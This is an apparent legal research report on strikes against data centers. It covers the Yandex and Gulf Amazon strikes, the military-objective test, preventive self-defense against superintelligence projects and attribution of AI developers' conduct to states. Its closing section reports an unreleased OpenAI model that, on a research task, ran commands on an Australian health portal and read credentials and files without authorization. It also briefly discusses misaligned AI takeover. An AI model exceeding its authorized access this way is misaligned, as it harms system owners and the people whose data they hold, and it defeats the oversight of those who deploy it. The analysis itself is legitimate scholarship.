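Western governments' reactions to the Yandex strikes are harder to establish. Silence from all of them would support the forecast that norms will adapt, but there is little evidence of it. Antoniuk's account of the first three strikes quotes Yandex, Shadayev and Zelenskyy but no foreign government. This is consistent with silence but doesn't prove it, and governments could also have criticized the strikes later or in private.

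If Western governments did say nothing, their silence could have explanations other than a new tolerance for bombing data centers: they were arming and financing Ukraine against an invasion, Russia had struck Ukrainian data centers first, and no deaths were reported at the Yandex sites. On the last point, Thanh Niên reports CSIS's observation that attacks on data centers usually kill few people and therefore attract less criticism, and that the attacker can always say the building served the enemy's armed forces.

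### Failures across the border

The October strikes disrupted services in countries that had no part in the war. Customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia had similar trouble, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). LB.ua also lists Georgia. The Amazon strikes similarly disrupted services around the Gulf.

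The complaints in these reports come from users rather than foreign ministries. This is to be expected when a taxi app fails for a few days and people can still book by phone. A government that protested to Kyiv over such an inconvenience would have been taking sides in a war. Kazakhstan stood to gain a little from the strikes. TechRadar reports that an executive at a Russian cloud company said interest in Kazakh data centers had increased, and that industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant some firms had started moving their computing abroad.

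The customers' states in the test case have more at stake, because their public bodies rent computing power directly from the campus. If a tax office or hospital lost its records, its government would find it hard to treat the strike as other people's dispute. The Gulf strikes resemble this case somewhat more than the Yandex strikes do, because they interrupted banking and permanently destroyed data. But Iranian missiles and drones were landing in many of the affected countries anyway, so it's impossible to separate anger about lost data from anger about the attacks.

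### The test for a military objective

Many of these strikes hit, or may have hit, dual-use facilities, which serve both civilian and military users. Under humanitarian law, an object is either a military objective or civilian, and there is no separate category for dual use. The definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but the definition binds them as customary law.

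First, the object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank does so by its nature. A data center full of rented servers normally does so only through its use (what the armed forces do with it now) or its purpose (what they will do with it later). Just Security stresses that a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon proves nothing about a particular building. The building itself must be in military service. Storing intelligence, planning operations and running military AI would all count, but storing personnel files for the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers would not. The standard is fairly low, but the contribution must be real rather than speculative.

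The second part is usually harder to meet. Destroying the object must offer a definite military advantage at the time. If the army has copies of its data elsewhere, the advantage shrinks, although according to Just Security it does not disappear. A data center also doesn't qualify just because a military AI model was once trained there. If the model has since been moved and the servers are now used for something else, bombing them brings no military advantage.

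An attacker will often be unsure what a data center does. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at the University of California, told reporters that nobody puts a sign on these buildings to say that they hold military data. On the prevailing view, which the Pentagon's law of war manual adopts, commanders must presume that an object is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. They don't need to be certain, and how much doubt the law tolerates depends on the context, including the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. But they must check before they attack, so Iran broke this rule if it really bombed Amazon's data centers to find out whether they were helping its enemies.

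Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to buildings that armies and civilians share.

If a data hall holds one rack of servers for an air force and ninety-nine for hospitals, most lawyers agree that the whole hall is a military objective. The United States and Israel conclude that an attacker therefore need not count damage to the hospital racks themselves, at least when it is impossible to hit one part of the hall and spare the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count that damage as civilian damage and look for a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the air force's servers. On both views, the attacker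 must count expected harm to people in or near the hall, as well as any deaths, injuries or physical damage that the outage is expected to cause elsewhere.

There is also a dispute about whether data are an "object". If they aren't, the permanent loss of customers' files in the Gulf was not in itself damage that Iran legally had to consider.

### Were the strikes lawful?

Just Security reaches no final verdict on whether the strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers were lawful, because it isn't publicly known whether the sites did military work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, and commanders often want computing close to the battlefield, since delays in sending data matter when AI helps to choose targets. But Pentagon rules generally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on its bases. No public evidence shows that the Gulf sites did military work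 for anyone. If they did none, and were not almost certain to do any later, the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects.

Moffet and Travers, two scholars at Queen's University Belfast, are less cautious and call the strikes likely war crimes. They argue that even proven military use might not have made the strikes lawful, because a drone can't hit only the military servers in a building that also runs water, transport or hospital systems. They cite an expert manual on cyber warfare, under which hackers who can disable only the military servers must not take down the whole center. This argument is weaker than their point about missing evidence, because the manual's rule assumes that a more precise weapon is available. If the attacker has none, a shared building is still one target under the prevailing view, subject to proportionality. Moffet and Travers have too little information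 to judge the strikes on Tehran's data centers, but think that these also risked being unlawful.

Mehr's article defends Iran. It correctly says that the military importance of data centers doesn't make every one of them a lawful target, and that a facility's status depends on what it actually does. It then concludes that Iran's strikes were legitimate because the sites supported American operations, but that support needs to be proved.

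The Yandex strikes have had less legal scrutiny. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, thinks they probably violated humanitarian law. Kubo Mačák, an expert in that law, says in the same Mitk article that there could be grounds for treating a data center as a military objective if the attacker knows that it stores military intelligence or powers military AI. The argument in LB.ua is that Russian data centers coordinate military supplies, process intelligence and carry communications. This may be true of some of them, but each building has to qualify as a military objective separately, and disrupting payments and online shopping is not a military advantage.

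The fact that Russia started also doesn't help Ukraine legally, because the 1977 protocol, which both countries have joined, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Retaliation is therefore only a political explanation. Kyiv may have unpublished evidence about Yandex's military work, and Moscow may have some about the Ukrainian sites, but for now their claims are equally hard to check.

### The 5 percent share in the test case

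A's missile strike would itself start an armed conflict, much as Iran's bombardment did with the UAE and Bahrain, so humanitarian law would apply to it.

No rule makes the 5 percent (50 megawatts) that C's armed forces rent too little. The servers pass the first part of the test if C's forces use them to select targets or analyze intelligence, but not if they use them for payroll. The second part is harder for A, because C is not fighting anyone there and A would have to point to an advantage in a war that A itself was starting. A could argue that C's forces would have used the servers against it as soon as the fighting began. This might be true, but A would need evidence, and in case of doubt the presumption would favor B's campus.

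A wants to strike because of the training run, but the run gives it an even weaker argument. A half-finished commercial model contributes nothing to C's armed forces. A would have to show that those forces were practically certain to use it, and the test excludes speculation such as a guess that any government would want so powerful a model for its army.

The layout of the campus might matter more than the military share. Large campuses consist of many buildings, and the first ones in Abu Dhabi have 100 megawatts each. Suppose B's campus has ten such buildings and C's forces rent half of one. A might then have a legal case for hitting that building, but the other nine would remain civilian, and a big training run would probably be in some of those.

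The result would be different if the cloud software spread C's military work over all ten buildings, as operators may do to keep a service running when one building fails. On the American and Israeli view, A could then treat the whole campus as a military target and ignore the civilian servers inside. On the ICRC's view, A would have to weigh the loss of 950 megawatts of civilian computing against the advantage of interrupting 50 megawatts of military computing, which C could perhaps move elsewhere within days. It is hard to see how A could justify the strike on that view.

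Moffet and Travers argue that governments' duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks requires them to keep military and civilian computing in physically separate places. B could make this separation a condition of C's lease. Separation would not stop missiles, but A could no longer use fifty megawatts of military work as an excuse for destroying the rest.

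## Whether building powerful AI can count as an armed attack

In the test case, C has neither attacked A nor threatened to. A would have to argue that the training run is itself an attack, or so close to one that the difference doesn't matter. Hendrycks and Khoja supply most of the argument. In the form A's lawyers would need, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- Sole control of superintelligence would give a state decisive power over all others, even those with nuclear weapons.
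- Rivals cannot trust the holder not to use that power against them.
- Once superintelligence exists, rivals can no longer defend themselves.
- Building it is therefore an imminent attack, and rivals may use force to stop it.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called sabotage threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that "pursuing ASI [artificial superintelligence] dominance can be considered an act of war".

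This is reasonable as a political complaint, but the UN Charter doesn't use the phrase "act of war". The phrase comes from older law, under which a government could treat many kinds of hostile behavior as grounds for war, whereas the Charter requires an armed attack. When Hendrycks and Khoja contrast MAIM with nuclear retaliation, they also write that states would disrupt projects they saw as imminent threats, "not in response to an attack". They weren't making a legal argument, but C's lawyers would quote the line.

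### Three positions on self-defense

According to Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions on when a state may use force: only after an attack has occurred, also when an attack is imminent, or also to prevent an attack it expects later.

*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, attributes the strictest position to Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup, three eminent lawyers of the last century. In their view, A could not strike even if all three of its premises were true, because C has done nothing to it yet. If a superintelligent attack would leave A no defense, this rule makes A wait for an attack it may not survive. Supporters of the rule worry more that, without a clear line, each government would judge for itself when it is in danger.

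Even if states may defend themselves against an imminent attack, that doesn't help A much if "imminent" has its ordinary meaning. C's great power would make an attack more dangerous, and A's distrust would make it more frightening, but neither shows that C is about to attack.

A's argument fits easily only if the law allows preventive force. *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* records that Israel's ambassador called the attack on Iran a "preventative strike" at the Security Council in June 2025. Milanovic says that most international lawyers consider preventive force "legally untenable", and scholars who signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog that summer rejected preventive self-defense outright. Just Security notes that some Western governments reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defense after the attack. But a government can do that without saying that the right covers preventive force.

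### The last window of opportunity

A's best argument relies on a looser reading of "imminent". Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer, proposed one in 2003 and applied it to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under his test, a state may strike first if the enemy intends to attack, is able to, and will soon be impossible to stop. The date of the expected attack doesn't matter, but the attack must be almost certain and the enemy must have "irrevocably committed itself" to it. If any element is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive and says it has no legal basis without the Security Council's approval.

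Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a related set of principles in 2012. He wrote them for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda, so applying them to states already goes beyond their original purpose. His eighth principle lists five factors for judging whether an attack is imminent, and Britain and Australia publicly endorsed them in 2017. In the journal Justice, Zipperstein and Tucker used similar factors to defend Israel's 2025 strikes.

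| Bethlehem's factor | Iran in 2025, as defenders of the strikes saw it | The training run in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | Iran could build a bomb quickly and hide it underground | The model is nearly finished, but C has no known plan to use it as a weapon |
| Probability of an attack | Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades | No evidence that C means to attack |
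| Part of a continuing pattern of armed activity | Missile exchanges in 2024, and attacks by Iran's allies | A and C are at peace |
| Likely scale of the harm | A nuclear attack on a small country | Possibly greater, but nobody knows |
| Later chances to act with less harm | Few, once Iran had a hidden bomb | Few, if A is right that no defense would remain |

A's case is strong on scale and on the lack of later chances to act. Bethlehem didn't say how much weight each factor should get, so A could argue that a threat to its existence should outweigh weak evidence on the others. Schmitt makes a version of this argument about Iran, saying that states deserve more leeway when a mistake could be fatal. But the factors are meant to establish that an armed attack is coming, and the size of the possible harm doesn't establish that. Nuclear powers can always do enormous harm to their rivals, and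 this doesn't show that they are about to attack.

A's window also differs from the one in Schmitt's test. The test concerns the last chance to stop an almost certain attack, whereas A is worried about its last chance to stop C from becoming able to attack. These are the same only if C is sure to attack once it can, and A's premise about trust shows only that A can't rule that out.

The looser test is probably not law. In Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller counts three states that have claimed a right to self-defense under it, the United States, Britain and Australia, and adds Israel as a probable fourth. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". A ministerial communiqué is only rough evidence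 of the legal opinions of 120 governments, but four states can't change a customary rule unless the others go along with it.

### Is the window really closing?

A lawyer who accepted the test would still want evidence for A's premises about power and defense. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to dominate the world completely, and questions whether winning the race would provide it. RAND argued in July 2026 that, in plausible middling scenarios, countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still overtake the winner later if they coped better with the risks.

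The claim that no defense would remain has also been made about nuclear weapons. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defended the Iran strikes by arguing that stopping an Iranian nuclear attack would be nearly impossible once the weapon was in service. Yet states without reliable missile defenses have lived with nuclear-armed enemies for decades because they could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that superintelligence might remove that ability. If so, A would be in a worse position than Israel, but this is a forecast about weapons nobody has invented.

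Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives to striking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take Cold War measures as their model and want to deter AI-fueled conflict partly by building resilience. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. If either approach could work, A's window isn't closing in the way it claims. (Whether A must try such measures first belongs to the separate requirement of necessity.)

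AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) stresses how hard it is to see how far C has got. This could also lead A to strike years early, or to strike a project that was never going to succeed.

### Capability and intent, from Osirak to Iran

Israel made an early version of the last-window argument in 1981 to defend its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. It told the Security Council that Iraq still considered itself at war with Israel, that the reactor would give Iraq the means to make bombs, and that bombing it after it started up would spread radioactivity over Baghdad. The argument included hostile intent, a growing capability and a deadline, but the Council condemned the raid.

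The self-defense argument for striking Iran was stronger on intent than on capability. Schmitt quotes Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, predicting in 2015 that Israel would not see the next 25 years, and saying in May 2025 that it should be "eradicated". But American intelligence had reported in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Schmitt therefore extended the capability requirement to include the likelihood of acquiring a weapon in the near term. Heller points out that Schmitt had required an existing capability in 2022, when he rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine. Heller also asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year. Schmitt thought reasonable lawyers could disagree about Iran, but the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concludes that the strikes were not lawful self-defense.

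A would have to stretch the test even further, because a half-trained general model is much further from an attack than a stock of highly enriched uranium is. Someone would have to finish the model, use it to invent weapons, build them and then decide to attack A.

Evidence of intent is harder to find too. Khamenei spoke openly about destroying Israel, but AI companies say they want to sell subscriptions and cure diseases. A could cite the title of the American AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note includes "Winning the Race", or Dario Amodei's remark, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". These are evidence that people want to get ahead, and perhaps stay ahead forever, but that is a long way from deciding to attack. A would also need to show that a company's ambitions are its government's.

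### Possession, threats and the 1996 opinion

States may generally arm themselves as they like. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found no rule limiting a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Lubin explains in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that international law barely regulates weapons development in peacetime and that the doctrine on threats of force is underdeveloped.

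The International Court of Justice came closest to this question in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Some governments had argued that possessing nuclear weapons was itself an unlawful threat to use force. The Court declined to make that a general rule. It accepted that possession may justify inferring that the owner is prepared to use the weapons. This readiness is an unlawful threat if the intended use would be unlawful, such as an attack on another state's territory or a defense that would necessarily be disproportionate.

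If owning a finished nuclear arsenal isn't automatically a threat of force, training a commercial model can hardly be one. Even an unlawful threat is not an armed attack, so A could protest, go to the Security Council or impose sanctions, but it couldn't start bombing on that ground alone.

The opinion also creates a difficulty for MAIM, because the Court held that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. It gave the example of threats meant to make a state follow or abandon "certain political or economic paths". If A's strike would not be lawful self-defense, A already violates the law by warning that it will bomb unless C stops training. Deterring C with threats of sabotage therefore depends on the same weak self-defense claim as the strike, at least when the sabotage would amount to force.

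A might cite the opinion's most famous passage, in which the Court could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. Schmitt cites it to support giving Israel more leeway. But the passage concerns what a state may do in self-defense and doesn't settle when self-defense begins. Dill, who compares international with domestic law, finds a tension in international law, which places some absolute limits on self-defense but also has features of a system in which the sovereign decides what survival requires in an emergency. A's leaders may act as if they had that power, but other governments need not accept their decision as law.

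### Corn and Jensen's assessment

The American law professors Gary Corn, once the top lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Eric Talbot Jensen published a chapter in 2024 on sabotaging China's AI development, and explain it in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States. On that view, the United States could not respond in self-defense.

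Corn and Jensen also ask whether building powerful AI could be prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide. They think it usually isn't, because a country doesn't coerce its rivals just by training a better model. If it did, the rivals could take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, to make a state stop breaking the law.

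Neither author objects to sabotage in principle. They think carefully designed cyber operations, such as corrupting the data China uses for training, could stay below the threshold of force and might be lawful. So they had good reason to find a right of self-defense if one was available, but they found none.

Corn and Jensen's chapter predates the much more capable models of 2026. Those models make A's premise about decisive power less far-fetched and increase the harm that a hostile state could do. But the chapter's conclusion depends on what China was doing to the United States, and a company that trains a stronger model is still not doing anything to A. The answer would change if C's government ordered its forces to use the model to disable A's nuclear deterrent, or used it in a cyberattack with effects like those of bombing. A would then be responding to the plan or the attack, and the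 training run would only be evidence of how serious it was.

The law might also have changed since 2024, because most members of the Security Council did not explicitly condemn the 2026 attack on Iran. Widespread silence can sometimes count as acceptance of a new rule, but only if states know what legal claim they are accepting and have reason to respond to it. In 2026, many had other reasons for saying little. Even if they had accepted the last-window test for an enemy close to getting a nuclear bomb, A would still need them to accept it for software.

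### A danger that nobody intends

A may instead fear that C's company will lose control of the model, which will then harm everybody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war and a takeover by misaligned AI as separate risks that depend on different assumptions. A's two justifications do too, because C must control a superintelligence to dominate the world with it, but C's intentions are irrelevant if nobody will control it. A could honestly fear both outcomes, but evidence for one would often weaken the case for the other.

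Loss of control fits self-defense badly because no state is attacking. In its 2003 ruling on American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice gave weight to whether Iran had aimed its mines and missiles at the United States in particular. Lawyers dispute how much intent should matter, but an accident in a company's data center involves no intent to attack anyone. When the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive fallout across Europe in 1986, nobody claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked the countries affected.

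States do have a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other countries. B might breach it by letting a reckless project continue. A could then demand that B stop the project and could take countermeasures, but the law doesn't allow those to include force.

International law also lets a state plead emergency when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. No government protested. A could cite this precedent, since Britain destroyed private foreign property to stop a disaster that nobody intended. But the ship was already wrecked and lay outside any other country's territory. The plea also can't excuse aggression, and a missile strike on a working campus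 in B would probably count as aggression.

A would have a better claim if a runaway system were already attacking its power grid from servers in B, and B couldn't or wouldn't shut them down. The United States and some other governments accept force against armed groups in similar circumstances. Whether software that nobody commands can count as such a group is an open question. But by then B and C would probably want the system stopped as much as A did, and B could consent to A using force.

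Before any harm occurs, the Security Council is a more natural place to take this fear. The Council can act on a "threat to the peace" even if nobody intends one, and in 2014 it treated the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as such a threat. A could therefore argue there that C's project endangers every member, including C, without proving hostile intent. If C has a veto, A would have to persuade C as well.

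## Whether a private developer's work can be attributed to its home state

Iraq's atomic energy commission owned and ran Osirak, the reactor Israel bombed in 1981, and Iran's enrichment plants also belonged to a government agency, so the state's connection to these sites was clear. Companies, by contrast, build most frontier AI. Even if the striking state, A, could show that a training run amounts to an attack, which is doubtful, it would still have to explain why the attack should be attributed to the developer's home state, C, rather than to a company registered there.

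Rules of attribution determine when conduct counts as a state's own. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. C starts with an advantage because the conduct of private people and companies is normally not attributed to the state. The Commission listed the exceptions, four of which could matter for an AI developer.

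| Article | Test | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 4: State organs | The body is part of the state, by law or in practice | An army laboratory trains a model |
| 5: Delegated public powers | The law gives a private body a governmental power, and it is using that power | A company uses its model to screen travelers and may refuse them entry |
| 8: Instruction, direction or control | The state instructed the company to do this particular thing, or controlled it while it did | An intelligence agency tells a company to send its AI agents into a foreign ministry's network |
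| 11: Later adoption | The state accepts the conduct as its own afterwards | A company's agents break in unprompted, and the government announces that it will keep the access and use it |

Article 5 covers a company's conduct only when the company is exercising governmental authority. The Commission gave the example of a railway company with police powers, whose arrests are attributable to the state but whose ticket sales are not. The company at the border would likewise act for the state when it turned a traveler away, but not when it trained its next model.

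The best-known case of adoption began in November 1979, when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became Iran's after Ayatollah Khomeini decided to keep the hostages to pressure Washington and other Iranian authorities went along with the decision. Ordinary praise isn't enough for adoption, so a president who congratulates a company on its new model does not make the company's work an act of the state.

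A state is also responsible for what its own organs do when they exceed their orders. If the army laboratory's software agents broke into a foreign network against instructions, the government would probably be as responsible as if a soldier had done it. But the Commission wrote this rule with people in mind, and no court has applied it to software.

### How much control is enough?

Most disputes about AI companies would fall under Article 8, where the hard question is how much control the state must have. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contra rebels, including money, weapons and training. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because that required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

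The ICJ (2007) applied the same standard to the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Yugoslavia, by then made up of Serbia and Montenegro, had financed these forces and paid some of their officers. The Court asked whether the forces depended on Yugoslavia so completely that they were merely its instrument, which would make all their conduct Yugoslavia's. It separately asked whether Yugoslavia had given instructions for the massacres or had effective control over them. Under this second test, a state can be responsible for an operation it ordered even if it does not control the group in general.

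The Court answered no to both. It accepted that the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most important operations without Yugoslav support. But it took their leaders' disagreements with Belgrade about strategy as evidence of a "qualified, but real, margin of independence". According to the Court's summary, everything indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

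The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test in 1999, in its appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. Under this test, the state need not have directed each operation, but it must do more than finance and equip the group. It must also help plan and supervise the group's military activity. The ICJ thought this test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but that as a rule of state responsibility it stretched the connection with the state "almost to breaking point".

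Some judges and scholars still prefer the looser test. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh, in a dissent published with the ICJ (2007) judgment, thought it more suitable when a state and a group share the aim of committing international crimes. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, also defended it. (He had been one of the judges in the Tadić appeal.)

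A would prefer the overall control test but wouldn't gain much from it, because money and equipment aren't enough under either test. The tribunal was also thinking of armed groups with a military hierarchy, and it is unclear whether a court would extend its reasoning to a software company. Al-Khasawneh's argument would help A even less, because training a model isn't an international crime.

### Four kinds of developer

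Suppose first that C's company sells only to the public. C's government taxes it, licenses its chip exports and perhaps subsidizes its power supply, but none of this makes the training run attributable to C. Owning shares in a company doesn't make a state responsible for its conduct either, so D isn't responsible for what happens on the campus merely because its fund holds a stake. After the Iranian revolution, an international tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible when the national oil company took an American firm's property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to order the seizure.

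The Emirati company G42 is a harder case because Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls it, is also the UAE's national security adviser. His position alone wouldn't make G42's work an act of the state, but an order he gave the company as an official could. Outsiders might never learn whether he gave an order as an official or as the person who controls the company.

Defense contracts strengthen the case for attributing a company's work to its home state, but usually not enough to establish it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide cloud services to the Pentagon under a shared contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions exclusively for the Defense Department, with data centers in Iowa and Virginia, while Google also handles some military work on its general public cloud. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told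 the outlet that a data center supporting this contract is a lawful target. He was referring to humanitarian law during a war, under which a building can be a military objective even if its owner is not part of the state.

In the test case, C is responsible for whatever its armed forces do with the 50 megawatts they rent, because those forces are a state organ. The company's work on the other 950 megawatts is not attributable to C. A contract could change this if C used it to assign the company a task rather than to buy a service. If the Pentagon hired a developer to break into a foreign network, the break-in would be attributable to the United States, but that would not make the United States responsible for the developer's next training run.

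A supplier can also refuse its government's terms and lose the contract. The Intercept notes that Anthropic's deal with the Pentagon collapsed over disagreements about safety guardrails, although Dario Amodei still wanted to work for the military. A company that can refuse such terms is at least as independent of its government as the Bosnian Serb leaders were of Belgrade.

A would probably be most suspicious of a Chinese developer. Under military-civil fusion, a national strategy that Xi Jinping promoted in the 2010s, China tries to develop civilian and military technology together. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. American officials have often cited this law as a reason to distrust the telecommunications company Huawei. For security planning, it may be sensible to assume that the Chinese army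 can get whatever a Chinese laboratory builds.

But attribution depends on whether the state exercised control, and a law that would let it do so doesn't prove that it did. The United States has comparable powers, including the Defense Production Act, under which a president can make companies put government orders first. If such powers were enough, the conduct of much of the world's industry would be attributable to some government. If an official does use the intelligence law to order a laboratory to do something specific, that act is China's under Article 8. The order would very likely be secret, so A might be right about the facts but unable to prove them.

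The public evidence mostly shows the Chinese army as a customer. *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, draws on the army's procurement documents, and CSET has examined thousands of requests for proposals that the army published in 2023 and 2024. An army that invites bids is generally buying from companies it doesn't run. Some of these contracts may still matter for attribution, because a company that builds a system to the army's specification is following the army's instructions for that system.

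Attribution is fairly easy for a government-directed national project. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on private companies such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, but the US Army decided what they should build and why. If C's government decides when a training run starts, what the model is for and who may use it, the run is C's conduct even if every engineer works for a private company. The national AI project proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission might well work this way. A government that awarded grants to competing companies and let them choose their own research would still be only a sponsor.

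Even then, A would have established only that C is responsible for building a powerful model, not that C has carried out an attack.

### Self-defense against a group that isn't a state

A could try to avoid the problem by claiming self-defense against the company itself. Article 51 of the UN Charter mentions an armed attack without specifying who must carry it out. The day after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defense in Resolution 1368, and it did so again later that month in Resolution 1373. Few governments objected when the United States then went to war in Afghanistan.

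The ICJ has been more cautious. In *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT*, its 2004 opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank, it described Article 51 as covering an armed attack "by one State against another State" and noted that Israel did not blame a foreign state for the attacks. An article in *JUSTICE* that argues Israel's side calls the passage ambiguous, with some reason. The Court added that the attacks came from territory Israel itself controlled, a point it would hardly have needed if only states could commit armed attacks.

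A year later the Court ruled on Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda said it was defending itself against rebels based there. The Court found that the rebels' attacks were not attributable to Congo and rejected Uganda's claim of self-defense. It declined to say whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could ever justify self-defense. Judges Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma criticized the Court for leaving this open and thought that such attacks could.

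Other lawyers and many governments have since moved toward a wider right. In a 2007 resolution that *JUSTICE* *JUSTICE* also cites, the Institut de Droit International, an association of senior international lawyers, accepted that Article 51 applies in principle to attacks by non-state actors. From 2014, the United States, Britain, France, Australia and several others told the Security Council that they were using force in self-defense against the Islamic State in Syria. Syria had not consented, and most of them did not claim that it had sent the group. Mexico and Brazil are among the governments that have publicly questioned this reading. (Whether a host state's failure to stop a group permits strikes on its soil is a further dispute.)

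Even the widest version would help A very little, because it removes the need to connect the attack with a state but still requires an attack. Al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, and the Islamic State held cities and had declared war on many countries, whereas C's company has only bought chips and trained a model. A would have to persuade the thirty customers' states that a firm to which they entrust their tax records belongs in the same category as those groups.

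### The duty to prevent harm to other states

A state can be responsible for failing to stop private conduct even if the conduct isn't attributable to it. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that every state has an obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

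Companies can trigger this duty too. From the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, Canada, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The two governments went to arbitration, and the tribunal held Canada responsible, ordered compensation, and set detailed rules for operating the smelter. A similar arrangement for a data center would mean testing and monitoring.

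The duty is one of due diligence, so a state has to make a reasonable effort but doesn't have to succeed. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ said that for genocide the duty arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and that what the state must do depends partly on how much influence it has. General Wesley Clark testified that the Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander not to carry out the Srebrenica massacre, "but he didn't listen to me", though Milošević denied saying it. Yugoslavia didn't control the killers, but it had more influence over them than any other state and did nothing with it. The Court therefore held that Yugoslavia had failed to prevent a genocide that was not legally its own act.

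This duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court expressly avoided deciding whether a general duty to prevent serious wrongs exists. A would therefore have to rely on the older cases about territory, which mainly support a claim against B, where the campus stands. C may have more practical influence because it regulates the company, but the law is less settled on whether a state must police its companies' work abroad.

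Timing is also a problem for A, which wants to strike before the model has harmed anyone. In the Bosnian case the Court held that a state breaches a duty to prevent something only once that thing happens. Before then, A could complain that B had not assessed the risk or consulted its neighbors, steps the Court has required in environmental disputes, but those are much smaller breaches.

A breach also does not give A permission to bomb. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy went back without Albania's consent and swept the mines. Britain argued that it was securing evidence and protecting itself. Although Albania was at fault and the mines were real, the Court unanimously held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. If a state that has just lost 44 sailors may not remove mines from another state's waters, A can hardly destroy a campus that has harmed nobody.

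### OpenAI's agents in Australia

A 2026 incident raised the question of attribution without any strike. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had given it a research task about public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on the system, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there, all without authorization. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

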